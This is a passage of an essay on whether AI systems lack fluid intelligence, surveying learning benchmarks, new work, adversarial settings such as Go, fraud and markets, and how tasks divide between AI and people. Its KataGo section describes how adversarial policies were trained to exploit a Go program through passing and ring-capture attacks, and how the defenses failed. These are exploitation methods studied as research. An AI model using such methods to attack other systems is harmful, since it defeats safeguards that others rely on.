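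Frequent retraining, unlike reading, can make a neural network lose what it learned before. Researchers have known about this problem since 1989. A model retrained every night on one firm's invoices would need protection against losing the tax rules it had already learned.

Their forecasts differ more than their accounts of the problem. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would by the end of 2028. Amodei said in the interview that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but that AI could earn trillions of dollars without it.

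### How well agents learn from experience

Many recent methods leave the model unchanged and store its experience outside it, as *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) describes. Others, such as SkillRL, also update the model. Two benchmarks from October 2026 tested unchanged models that could keep notes or records.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games for *Learn2Play Bench*, with unfamiliar hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work doesn't help. Agents played each game five or ten times. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game, and the researchers afterwards picked out those with the highest peak scores.

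| Player | Peak score | Average score | Improvement per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |

Only the very best students had higher peak scores than the best agents, and those students' average scores were lower. Memory helped the agents. In a simpler setup, Opus 5 averaged 36.6 when it lost all memory between attempts and 48.2 when it could reread complete records of earlier attempts. This weakens Patel's claim, made about the models of mid-2025, that users are stuck with the abilities a model starts with.

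The games also support some of his worries about written notes. After a single combination of ingredients failed, one agent wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. The model Kimi K3 did better with complete records than with any method that condensed experience into lessons, though Opus 5 averaged slightly higher with two of the condensing methods than with complete records.

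Agents often learned more slowly when characters or layouts changed between attempts but the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5's improvement per attempt fell from 4.90 to 2.23 points, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Some weaker agents kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed. An accounts agent with this weakness might pay half of every invoice from a new supplier because that had worked with the previous supplier.

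*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same job. In one task, an agent lists the bug fixes that affect a company's chip, and later uses the list to repair the design and write a notice to customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it fails if it misses any one of about 27 requirements. With feedback and one chance to revise, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and finished 23.3 percent of the tasks.

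The system may have learned despite its low completion rate. It passed 86 percent of first assignments, and 66, 69, 85 and 70 percent of the later assignments it reached. Requiring four or five such passes in a row is enough to make the completion rate low. Later assignments are harder because they have more requirements, but the system reached them only in tasks that suited it. Isolating the value of experience would require running the same system with its memory erased between tasks, which the main experiments did not do.

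Agents can therefore learn some local rules quickly when they can try things and see clear results. Neither benchmark tests whether they could match a colleague after six months in the same job.

### Kinds of work that did not exist before

The firm already has the local knowledge that a model lacks, but some other work is new to nearly everyone. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions of the index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's descriptions of their jobs. They estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added to the index since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work.

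The estimate is rough because the Census Bureau does not count workers by detailed title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if a third of the titles in an occupation were new, a third of its workers held new titles. Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) summarizes later research by the same economists, which found that 18 percent of workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. That suggests a much slower pace, even allowing for the shorter period.

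A new title also doesn't always mean a new kind of problem. The Bureau adds a title to the index only once it is common enough, so "sommelier" was added in 2010, long after restaurants had begun employing them. Many new titles are specialties within older trades, such as electricians who install solar panels. New kinds of work can take decades to appear in the index. Orville and Wilbur Wright described themselves as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as airplane inventors in 1910, but "airplane designer" was added only in 1950. By the time a title is official, an AI developer could have years of examples to train a model on.

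The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model in which new tasks keep people employed despite automation. Machines take over older tasks, while new ones appear in which people have the greatest advantage. People's share of income can stay stable indefinitely if new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, but it falls if automation is faster. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) attributes people's advantage in new tasks to expertise. New work creates skills that few people have yet, so employers pay more for them.

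Whether people keep their advantage in learning new work may depend on fluid intelligence. Automation removed most farm jobs without causing permanent mass unemployment because people moved to new tasks. Horses could not, and engines eventually replaced them. Today's AI usually needs many examples of a task, so people can do new work first and produce the examples from which AI later learns. On this argument, people run out of new tasks only when AI can learn them at least as quickly, as well and as cheaply as people can.

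One objection is that people would still have a comparative advantage at some tasks. If AI is a thousand times faster than a person at one task and a hundred times faster at another, both can gain when the person does the second. But the gain may be too small to pay a living wage or to justify the trouble of dealing with a person.

### How retraining can stand in for fluid intelligence

A simple model shows how much new work AI systems would leave uncovered. Let *a* be the share of work that becomes new each year, and *L* the time in years that developers need to train systems for it. At any moment, the systems can do everything except the work that appeared within the last *L* years, so the uncovered share is about:

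*a* × *L*

If 10 percent of work is new each year and training on it takes six months, then at any given time 5 percent of work is not yet covered by training. The tasks in that 5 percent keep changing as training covers older ones and new ones appear.

| Work that becomes new each year | Training takes a year | Six months | One week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.2% |
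| 30% | 30% | 15% | 0.6% |

Nobody has measured *a* directly. The estimate of 60 percent since 1940 implies that about 1.2 percent of work became new each year, and the estimate of 18 percent since 1970 implies about 0.4 percent. These figures leave out changes within old job titles, which may be much larger. Accountants had the same title in 1940, but their software and many tax rules have changed since. But a model may handle a revised tax form without retraining.

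Suppose that systems also have enough fluid intelligence to do a fraction *f* of new work without first being trained on it. The uncovered share becomes *a* × *L* × (1 − *f*). Halving the training time then reduces this share by as much as enabling systems to solve half of all new problems unaided. This supports the case for trained skill, because a developer who cannot make a model more adaptable may still be able to retrain it faster.

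It also suggests that people could lose most of their new tasks long before AI learns as efficiently as they do. If *a* is 10 percent and training takes six months, new work gives people an advantage in only 5 percent of all work at any given time. To keep that share at 20 percent, new work would have to appear four times as fast. Many people also need years to qualify for a new specialty, and by then a model might already have learned it from the few who started early.

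However, the formula assumes that training eventually covers everything. If a share *u* of work always stays out of reach, the uncovered share is:

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *a* × *L*

If *u* is 3 percent and *a* is 10 percent, cutting the training time from six months to a week reduces the uncovered share from about 8 percent to just over 3 percent, and even instant retraining would not reduce it below 3 percent.

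One-off events belong in *u*. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, hospital managers had to reorganize wards for a disease that doctors barely understood. A model trained six months later on their decisions would have been useful in the next wave but too late for the first. During the first wave, a model without fluid intelligence could have helped only to the extent that the crisis was a combination of familiar problems.

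Other work lasts but provides too few examples. A new tax might apply to only thirty companies, each with its own circumstances. Learning from notes may work better than retraining in these cases, since agents in the *Learn2Play* games improved within five or ten attempts. But they could restart a game after a mistake, and the software showed their score. A company that files an incorrect tax return may get a fine, and only after a year or two.

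Training also fails when nobody can tell whether an attempt succeeded. If a retailer closes its shops in a region and profits rise, the closures may have helped, or demand may have grown everywhere, and the retailer can't reopen the shops to find out. Faster retraining would not help a model learn from this case. People get no better feedback on such decisions, so any advantage they have must come from reasoning about the case itself.

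## Fraud, markets and games: opponents who create unfamiliar situations

In competitive work, an opponent can look for the cases an AI system handles badly and produce more of them. Changes in tax law and outbreaks of disease also create new work, but that work doesn't depend on what AI systems are bad at. Suppose an insurer's software gets one type of claim wrong, and that type normally makes up one claim in a thousand, too few to be worth training on. If fraudsters discover the error, they can make such claims common by submitting them every day.

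### When a fixed strategy is a weakness

Suppose that a program plays rock-paper-scissors for one point a round. It plays rock 40 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 30 percent each. An opponent who notices this can play paper every time, which beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors. The opponent's average gain per round is:

0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 − 0.30 × 1 = 0.10

If the program picks each move with probability one third, every reply averages exactly 0, even if the opponent knows the program's rule. This strategy is as fixed as the first program's, so the first program loses because it departs from the *Nash equilibrium*, not because it never changes. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

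*Exploitability* measures the size of this weakness. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the amount each player could gain by switching to the best possible reply, averaged over the players. If both players use the 40/30/30 mix, each averages 0 but could earn 0.10 by switching to paper, so exploitability is 0.10. It is 0 only in equilibrium. According to the same study, a brittle program can score well against a fixed set of opponents by learning their quirks. Similarly, a bank that tests its fraud detector only on last year's fraud could overrate a detector that has learned only the patterns in those cases.

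The drawback of equilibrium play is that the even mix only breaks even, on average, against someone who plays rock every time. A player who wants to profit from weak opponents has to depart from equilibrium, which gives a strong opponent something to exploit. In complicated games such as Go, which has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, nobody can compute the equilibrium. Researchers can only train an opponent to beat a program and see how often it wins, which shows that the program is at least that exploitable.

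### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by *self-play*, playing huge numbers of games against itself. The researchers instead trained their attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could look up the move KataGo's neural network would play in any position, but had no access to the network's internal settings.

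The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was open, and this attacker lost every game.

They repeated the process against the patched program and found a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 percent of games against an unpatched KataGo that ran 4,096 search steps before each move, enough to make it much stronger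 than the best human players. With 10 million steps, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked with beginners on a public Go server. But an expert on the team learned its method from its games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on the server. He also won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

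The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, takes the Go result as a sign that AI is fragile in rare cases and that people will remain useful there. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses. A narrow program found the ring attack using the equivalent of about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics chip, or 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. People then understood the attack from a few games, which is closer to fluid intelligence, but finding it required only more training.

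### Attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was this practice on ring positions, which KataGo's developers had continued. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo then trained against it. For the third, they built a new Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the ring problem came from KataGo's design. They then trained new attackers against each defense. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and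 with a figure from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research group FAR.AI:

| Program attacked | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
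| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

No defense in the table survived a newly trained attacker. The attackers differ from row to row, so the table does not show a trend over time. Most of the attacks used rings again, but changed the ring's size or the group inside it. People can hardly tell these variations apart and find all of them easy to handle, but KataGo had to learn them almost one by one. One attacker also found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

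Another design, which mixes two kinds of network, cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70 to 24 percent (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*). But the researchers measured this on 24 recorded games and did not train a new attacker against their program.

These results are the best evidence in this area for the skeptic's view that trained skill is not enough. KataGo had trained on far more Go than any person has seen, yet it lacked a concept that a beginner can learn in minutes. Searching longer helped only up to a point. In five positions from games it had lost, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion search steps, presumably because its search relies on the same network that misjudges rings. However, KataGo is a small, specialized program whose networks take up less than a gigabyte. A language model trained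 on explanations of the ring attack might learn the concept in a way that KataGo cannot.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026). He had studied the program for months. The handicap put him about 18 points ahead at the start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on these terms.

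In this match, the machine created the unfamiliar situations. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin lost his lead in the first game after KataGo played an opening move he was not used to. In the second game, he chose a long, well-studied sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves, which left KataGo less room to surprise him. A company can similarly protect an AI system by restricting what the other side can do, for example with standard contracts or limits on transfer size.

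### Fraud

Criminals with stolen card numbers can probe a bank's software much as the attackers probed KataGo, by making small purchases, seeing which ones the bank approves and adjusting. They also switch to another type of fraud when one is blocked. British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2008, losses from lost and stolen cards fell by about half, while losses from fraud by phone, mail and internet more than doubled, partly because people were shopping online more.

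A fraud detector therefore gets worse if nobody updates it. Suppose it catches 90 percent of fraud at first, and each month criminals replace a fifth of the methods it can detect with methods it always misses. It would catch 46 percent after three months and 24 percent after six. These rates are made up, and banks have good reason to keep their real rates secret.

Retraining helps, but the bank learns about new fraud slowly. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues analyzed more than 75 million card payments made over three years. They explain that investigators can check only a few suspicious payments a day, and that the bank learns about most other fraud when customers dispute a charge, often much later. They found that a detector works better if it learns separately from the investigators' recent cases, because the far more numerous older payments otherwise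 outweigh them.

Even so, banks let software approve or refuse nearly every card payment. The Nilson Report, a payments-industry newsletter, has put worldwide losses from card fraud at roughly 7 cents per $100 spent. Banks can absorb this loss, and a detector only has to make most fraud unprofitable. A bank that misses a new trick may lose a few hundred dollars each time until it blocks the trick, whereas KataGo loses a whole game through one mistake. Card payments therefore support the argument for trained skill, although banks also employ people to investigate new kinds of fraud.

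### Financial markets

A trading strategy can stop working even if nobody attacks it. If a certain kind of stock tends to rise in January, traders who know this will buy it in December, which raises the price early and removes the January gain.

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured this effect in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They examined 97 signals that academics had claimed could predict stock returns. On average, the returns from trading on a signal were 26 percent lower between the end of the original study's data and its publication, and 58 percent lower after publication. A signal that earned 10 percent a year in the original data would earn 7.4 percent before publication and 4.2 percent afterwards. Some of the early decline probably occurred because the signals were partly coincidences in the original data. McLean and Pontiff attribute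 the further decline, 32 percent of the original return, to investors who learned about the signals from the research.

The signals kept some of their value, perhaps because some are expensive or risky to trade on. But even a model that has learned every published strategy would need new information or a new idea to keep earning more than the market, because competitors know those strategies too.

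Tests of language models as traders have so far given little reason to think they can do this. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) tested strategies that had looked good in earlier studies on more than 100 stocks and other securities over two decades, and most of their advantage disappeared. The strategies were too cautious when prices were rising and took too much risk when prices were falling. In October 2025, the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. After about two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max was up by about 22 percent and one other model had made a small profit. The other four had lost money, two of them more than half of their $10,000. But results from two weeks of trading with borrowed money mostly reflect luck, and all six models are now a year old.

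Failure to beat the market would also be weak evidence that a model lacks fluid intelligence, since most professional fund managers fail too. The economist William Sharpe pointed out that active investors as a group must earn the market's return before costs, so one can do better only if another does worse. AI systems could therefore do all the world's trading without beating the market on average.

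### Whether self-play and retraining are enough

A system can also meet unfamiliar situations in training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Programs trained solely to beat Solly won about one point per round against a version with very little training, but steadily less against versions that had practiced longer. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that learned to exploit weak players. In a small version of poker, it did so while roughly breaking even against an equilibrium player. Trained skill can therefore be enough to make a program hard to exploit, at least in games with few possible moves.

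KataGo shows why self-play may fail in a larger game, since an opponent with the same blind spot as the program will never exploit it. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating a program while attackers are still learning to beat it. Defending against any one known attack took little computation, and in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. But the attackers still had the advantage, because they needed only one attack that the defender couldn't handle.

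How much this matters depends on how much the defender loses before catching up. A bank can learn from a thousand small frauds, but a company that sells a subsidiary for too little to a cleverer negotiator can't redo the sale once it has a better model.

### Whether people are harder to exploit

People are predictable opponents too. In rock-paper-scissors they favor rock on the first move, and they tend to change their choice in predictable ways after a win or a loss. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1. Each played 300-round games against simple programs with hidden patterns. The strongest models won more often than people and also beat programs with more complicated patterns. The researchers attribute this to the models' more detailed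 picture of what the opponent would do next.

The models adapted during the game without retraining, which is some evidence against the idea that they can only repeat learned responses. The experiment also shows that language models can exploit opponents. But the simple programs were not searching for weaknesses in the models, so the experiment does not show that the models would be hard to exploit.

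Even if a model is no easier to fool than a person, a successful trick can do more damage. A fraudster who deceives one bank clerk has to start again with the next, but a trick that fools one copy of a model may work on all ten thousand copies a bank runs. An attacker who obtains a copy can also test a million tricks in private, whereas a clerk would become suspicious after a few. Attacks can also work on systems the attacker has never practiced against. The ring attack, trained only on KataGo, won 6 percent of games against Leela Zero, another strong program that the best human players almost never beat.

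### How much work has an opponent

Most paid work has no opponent in the strict sense. A roof does not start leaking in new ways because the roofer has learned to fix it. In the United States, sales, legal and protective occupations together employ about 12 percent of workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but this is a crude measure of adversarial work. It includes cashiers, who seldom face an opponent, and leaves out purchasing managers, who often do.

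Much of the work in these occupations is also familiar. A lawyer in a trial faces an opponent paid to find the argument she has not prepared for, but she may spend most of her year drafting contracts and filling in forms. Courts limit surprises by requiring both sides to disclose evidence in advance. Competition between products is slower. A company usually has months to respond to a rival's cheaper phone, which may be long enough to retrain a model.

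Sales and negotiation are more exposed, because customers can learn how an AI system behaves. If an AI sales agent always offers a 10 percent discount after the third refusal and one customer posts this online, other customers will refuse three times. A human salesperson with the same habit would notice within about a week, and few customers would have learned about it. The company could solve the problem by making the discount less predictable or by setting non-negotiable prices.

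Automation can also create opponents. When software filters job applications, applicants rewrite them to suit the filter. If an insurer's system pays every claim under $500 without checking, it will soon receive many claims for $490. Clerks who pay invoices already face criminals who send fake ones, and those criminals would send more if software paid the invoices and they knew exactly what it checked. The share of work that involves opponents therefore depends on how much money someone can make by fooling the system, as well as on the type of job.

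Adversarial work may matter less to total output than the hours spent on it suggest. If both companies in a lawsuit hire better lawyers, their chances of winning may not change, and the economy produces nothing extra. People could keep doing such work themselves without holding back the production of houses or medicines. Fraud prevention is different, because companies will not automate payments, lending or insurance if they expect criminals to empty the accounts.

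## Dividing work between AI and people

A company can automate most of a job with AI that can't solve unfamiliar problems, as long as people handle those problems. Economists have studied two ways to divide the work. In the first, AI estimates the likely outcomes of each decision, and a person judges how much each outcome matters. In the second, AI handles the familiar cases and passes the others to people. Either way, the results depend on how much work is left for people and whether the difficult cases reach them.

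### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) describes modern AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. In the paper, *prediction* means using known information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent, and *judgment* means working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be.

In their model, someone chooses between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky one, which pays R in one state of the world and a smaller amount r in another. If *p* is the probability of the better state, the risky action is worth taking when:

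*p*R + (1 − *p*)r > S

AI supplies *p*, and a person works out R and r. Suppose a bank gains $10 if it approves a large legitimate payment, loses $40 if it approves a fraudulent one, and gains nothing if it refuses. It should then approve any payment that is more than 80 percent likely to be legitimate. But if refusing a legitimate payment would cost the bank $50 by driving the customer away, it should approve any payment that is more than 40 percent likely to be legitimate. The threshold depends on the bank's judgment of what a refusal costs, even when the AI's prediction stays the same.

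Judgment takes time in the model because nobody knows at first whether the risky action yields R or r in a particular state. Let *v* be the chance that it yields R. Someone who finds out will take the risky action if it yields R and otherwise take the safe action, which yields S, so the average outcome is *v*R + (1 − *v*)S. If R is 20, S is 10 and *v* is 0.3, this average is 13, so thinking is worthwhile only if the delay reduces it by less than about 23 percent. Good predictions reduce the thinking required. For example, a doctor who knows which disease a patient has can weigh the treatments for that disease and ignore the rest.

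### Why rare cases are hard to prepare for

A company can also decide in advance how to respond to a type of case and write that response into software. This pays off for common cases. If an expert needs $500 worth of time to work out the right response, and the better response gains $50 per case, the work pays for itself after ten cases. A company with 100,000 cases a year would recover the cost in one year if the type makes up one case in 10,000, but would need 100 years if it makes up one in a million.

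Someone also has to think of the case beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues quote the economist Jean Tirole on this point about contracts. A buyer and a seller could foresee that the price of oil might rise, but they may not think to link their contract to that price.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that machines, rather than people, may handle the very rarest cases. If nobody knows the best response to a case, software can take the safe action as well as a person can. People would then be most useful for moderately rare cases, which AI can identify but which come up too rarely for anyone to have programmed a response.

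With the numbers above, suppose 90 percent of cases are common, 8 percent are moderately rare and 2 percent are very rare. Programmed judgment earns 13 on each common case. People earn 11.7 on each moderately rare case, after losing a tenth of the value to delay, and the safe action earns 10 on each very rare one. The average is about 12.8 per case. Without people, the company would take the safe action on the moderately rare cases too and average 12.7, so using people raises the average by only about 1 percent.

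This result depends on the default action being safe. If the default action lost 500 on each very rare case instead of gaining 10, the average would fall from 12.8 to 2.6. An insurer can usually wait a week before settling a baffling claim, but a driverless car that stops in a burning street may be in more danger than one that keeps going.

### Why better AI might make people more useful

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), distinguishes two kinds of judgment. *Payoff judgment* is knowing what to do in a given situation, such as which treatment to give after a diagnosis. *Opportunity judgment* is noticing that something could be improved.

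They model a product designer who has a probability γ of spotting a possible improvement. If she spots one, she makes it and looks for another, and she stops when she can't find any more. If each improvement has a net value of M, the expected value of her work is:

γM / (1 − γ)

A designer with a γ of 0.5 produces M on average, and one with a γ of 0.9 produces 9M. If a new tool doubles M, the better designer gains nine times as much as the other. In this model, AI makes the ability to notice opportunities more valuable and skill in acting on them less valuable.

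Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better AI may make companies less willing to automate fully. A fully automated system has to rely on judgments that people made in advance, while a person with a good tool can judge each situation as it arises. They point to cash machines, which led banks to employ more people, and to AT&T, which took nearly a century to automate its call switching completely. However, their conclusion depends on AI being unable to make such judgments itself. If it can, better AI improves the automated system too.

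### Whether AI can learn judgment from past choices

Agrawal and colleagues assumed in 2019 that only people could exercise judgment. They thought AI could not infer what people value, except through simple experiments in closed settings. Since then, developers have trained language models on millions of human choices between possible answers, and the models have learned to predict which answer people will prefer. Judgment about familiar matters is therefore at least partly predictable.

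Past choices are a weaker guide to rare choices. Software that studied the bank's decisions could learn that it approves payments more than 80 percent likely to be legitimate and refuses those below that threshold. The software could then copy the bank's decisions, but it couldn't work out the gains and losses behind them. A second bank that gains $100 on a legitimate payment and loses $400 on a fraudulent one would have the same threshold. If a new law added a $100 penalty for every fraudulent payment a bank approves, the first bank should raise its threshold to about 93 percent and the second to about 83 percent. The first bank should then refuse a payment that is 90 percent likely to be legitimate, while the second should still approve it.

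Choices also mix judgment with prediction. A doctor who doesn't order a biopsy may think the lump is harmless, or she may think the patient is too frail for the procedure. A model that can't distinguish between these reasons may copy her decision for a patient it doesn't suit. It might learn more from her reasons if she wrote them down.

Researchers could test how predictable judgment is by training a model on a company's past decisions and scoring its predictions of later ones separately for common and rare cases. They would also need to know how often two experts agree, because if experts make the same choice in only 80 percent of rare cases, a model that matches one of them 80 percent of the time is doing as well as a colleague would. The skeptic's view would gain support if the model matched experts on common cases but fell far behind them on rare ones, even when given a full account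 of the company's aims.

Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, argues that AI will never acquire some kinds of human judgment because they rest on personal experience that no training data records. His examples include a teacher who senses that a student has stopped listening and a doctor who has helped many patients through bad news. But the teacher is responding to cues that a camera could also record, such as the student's face and posture. Wong may be right that text leaves out a great deal, but other kinds of data might supply it.

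### What people can afford to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect AI agents to take over much of the judgment that Agrawal and colleagues leave to people. In their model, the scarce resource is people's time for checking what the agents have done. They replace the old division between routine and non-routine work with one between measurable and non-measurable work. They argue that once someone can measure how well a task has been done, companies can automate it, however prestigious or complex.

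They sort work into four kinds by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of checking the result. The names below are theirs, but the examples are illustrative.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: a short program with good tests | Runaway Risk Zone: a thousand-page review of a company before a merger |
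| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a leaking roof | Pure Tacit Zone: mentoring a young manager |

Chat, images and short pieces of code were among the first widely used applications of AI. Catalini and colleagues think this is because people can check them in seconds. They expect the cost of automation to keep falling quickly, while human attention limits how far the cost of checking can fall. Companies would then be tempted to use results that nobody has checked.

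Their argument is theoretical, and they did not measure how much work belongs in each zone. Checking can also get easier. For instance, software can verify a formal mathematical proof, however long the proof took to find. But their argument identifies a weakness in dividing work by judgment, because a person who specifies what she wants but can't tell whether she got it has little control over the result.

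### Radiology

Radiologists seemed likely to be among the first professionals that AI would replace. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. A year later, a system called CheXNet beat radiologists on some benchmarks.

Agrawal and colleagues used radiology to illustrate their model. In their example, software gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6 percent chance of being benign. Whether to do a biopsy still depends on how bad the procedure would be compared with a missed cancer. If a missed cancer is twenty times as bad as a biopsy, the doctor should leave the mass alone only if it is more than 95 percent likely to be benign. For a very frail patient, a biopsy might be almost half as bad as a missed cancer, and leaving the mass alone could be the better choice. Agrawal and colleagues point out that another doctor, or someone in a new kind of job,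 could make this decision instead of the radiologist.

Demand for radiologists has grown since Hinton's prediction. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) says that demand and wages are at record levels, citing Deena Mousa's article in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Mousa reported that US training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025 and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average.

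AI has proved useful for reading scans. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, software rated each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists then read the high-risk scans and one read the others, instead of two reading every scan. Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. Follow-up results published in early 2026 showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. An increase would have suggested that the new system was missing more cancers.

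On difficult scans, however, general-purpose models in 2025 were much less accurate than specialists. On 50 hard cases in a test called Radiology's Last Exam, specialists got 83 percent right and GPT-5 got 30 percent. That result is a year old, and newer models may do much better.

Radiologists can keep their jobs even if the number of scans they read falls sharply, because they do other work too. If reading scans takes 40 percent of their time, a 44 percent cut in readings saves less than 18 percent of their total time. Growth in demand of 4 percent a year would offset that saving in about five years.

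The number of radiologists is a poor measure of how much their job requires fluid intelligence, though, because many could stay employed even if AI read scans perfectly. Garicano says that real scans vary more than test scans, which is consistent with the skeptic's view, but also that someone has to take legal responsibility. Radiologists communicate with patients and other doctors as well.

### Passing unfamiliar cases to experts

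Companies divided work by difficulty long before AI. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) explains that it is often hard to tell in advance who can solve a problem, so a company lets ordinary workers try first. These workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists, who would otherwise waste time on routine work. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

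*Escalation* is the same arrangement with software in the lower position, passing a case to a person because it cannot handle the case itself. Let *z* be the share of cases that the system solves and *h* the time an expert needs for each of the others, as a fraction of the time the system's worker-equivalent spends on one case. The number of such systems that one expert can support is:

1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

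If *h* is one half, one expert can support 40 systems that each solve 95 percent of cases, or 200 systems that each solve 99 percent. A small improvement in training coverage can therefore greatly reduce the number of experts a company needs.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) studies what happens to people in such hierarchies when AI can work by itself. If AI knows about as much as ordinary workers did before, it takes over routine work and people shift towards solving the exceptions. The most knowledgeable people gain, because they can now supervise cheap AI workers, while the least knowledgeable lose. If AI instead knows as much as the old specialists, some specialists move to routine work, and less knowledgeable people take the problems they can't solve to AI.

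The model ranks all problems on one scale of difficulty, so whoever knows more can solve every problem that others can. This assumption doesn't fit the dispute about fluid intelligence well, because there AI may know far more than a person and still fail at something she finds easy. *The Turing Valley* (2024) allows people and AI to have different kinds of knowledge. It shows that a person may then be more likely to solve a problem that AI has failed at than an ordinary problem. For example, a claims adjuster might assess 60 percent of all claims correctly, but 80 percent of those the software gets wrong, because those claims depend on something she can see when she visits the house.

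*Genius on Demand* considers who should get which question if a manager knows how far each one lies from existing knowledge. In this paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) compare routine workers, who extend what is already known, with "geniuses", who work out new answers at a cost that rises with the distance *d*. The value of their answers is:

routine worker: 1 − *d*/*q*, or 0 if *d* is greater than *q*

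genius: 1 − η*d*²

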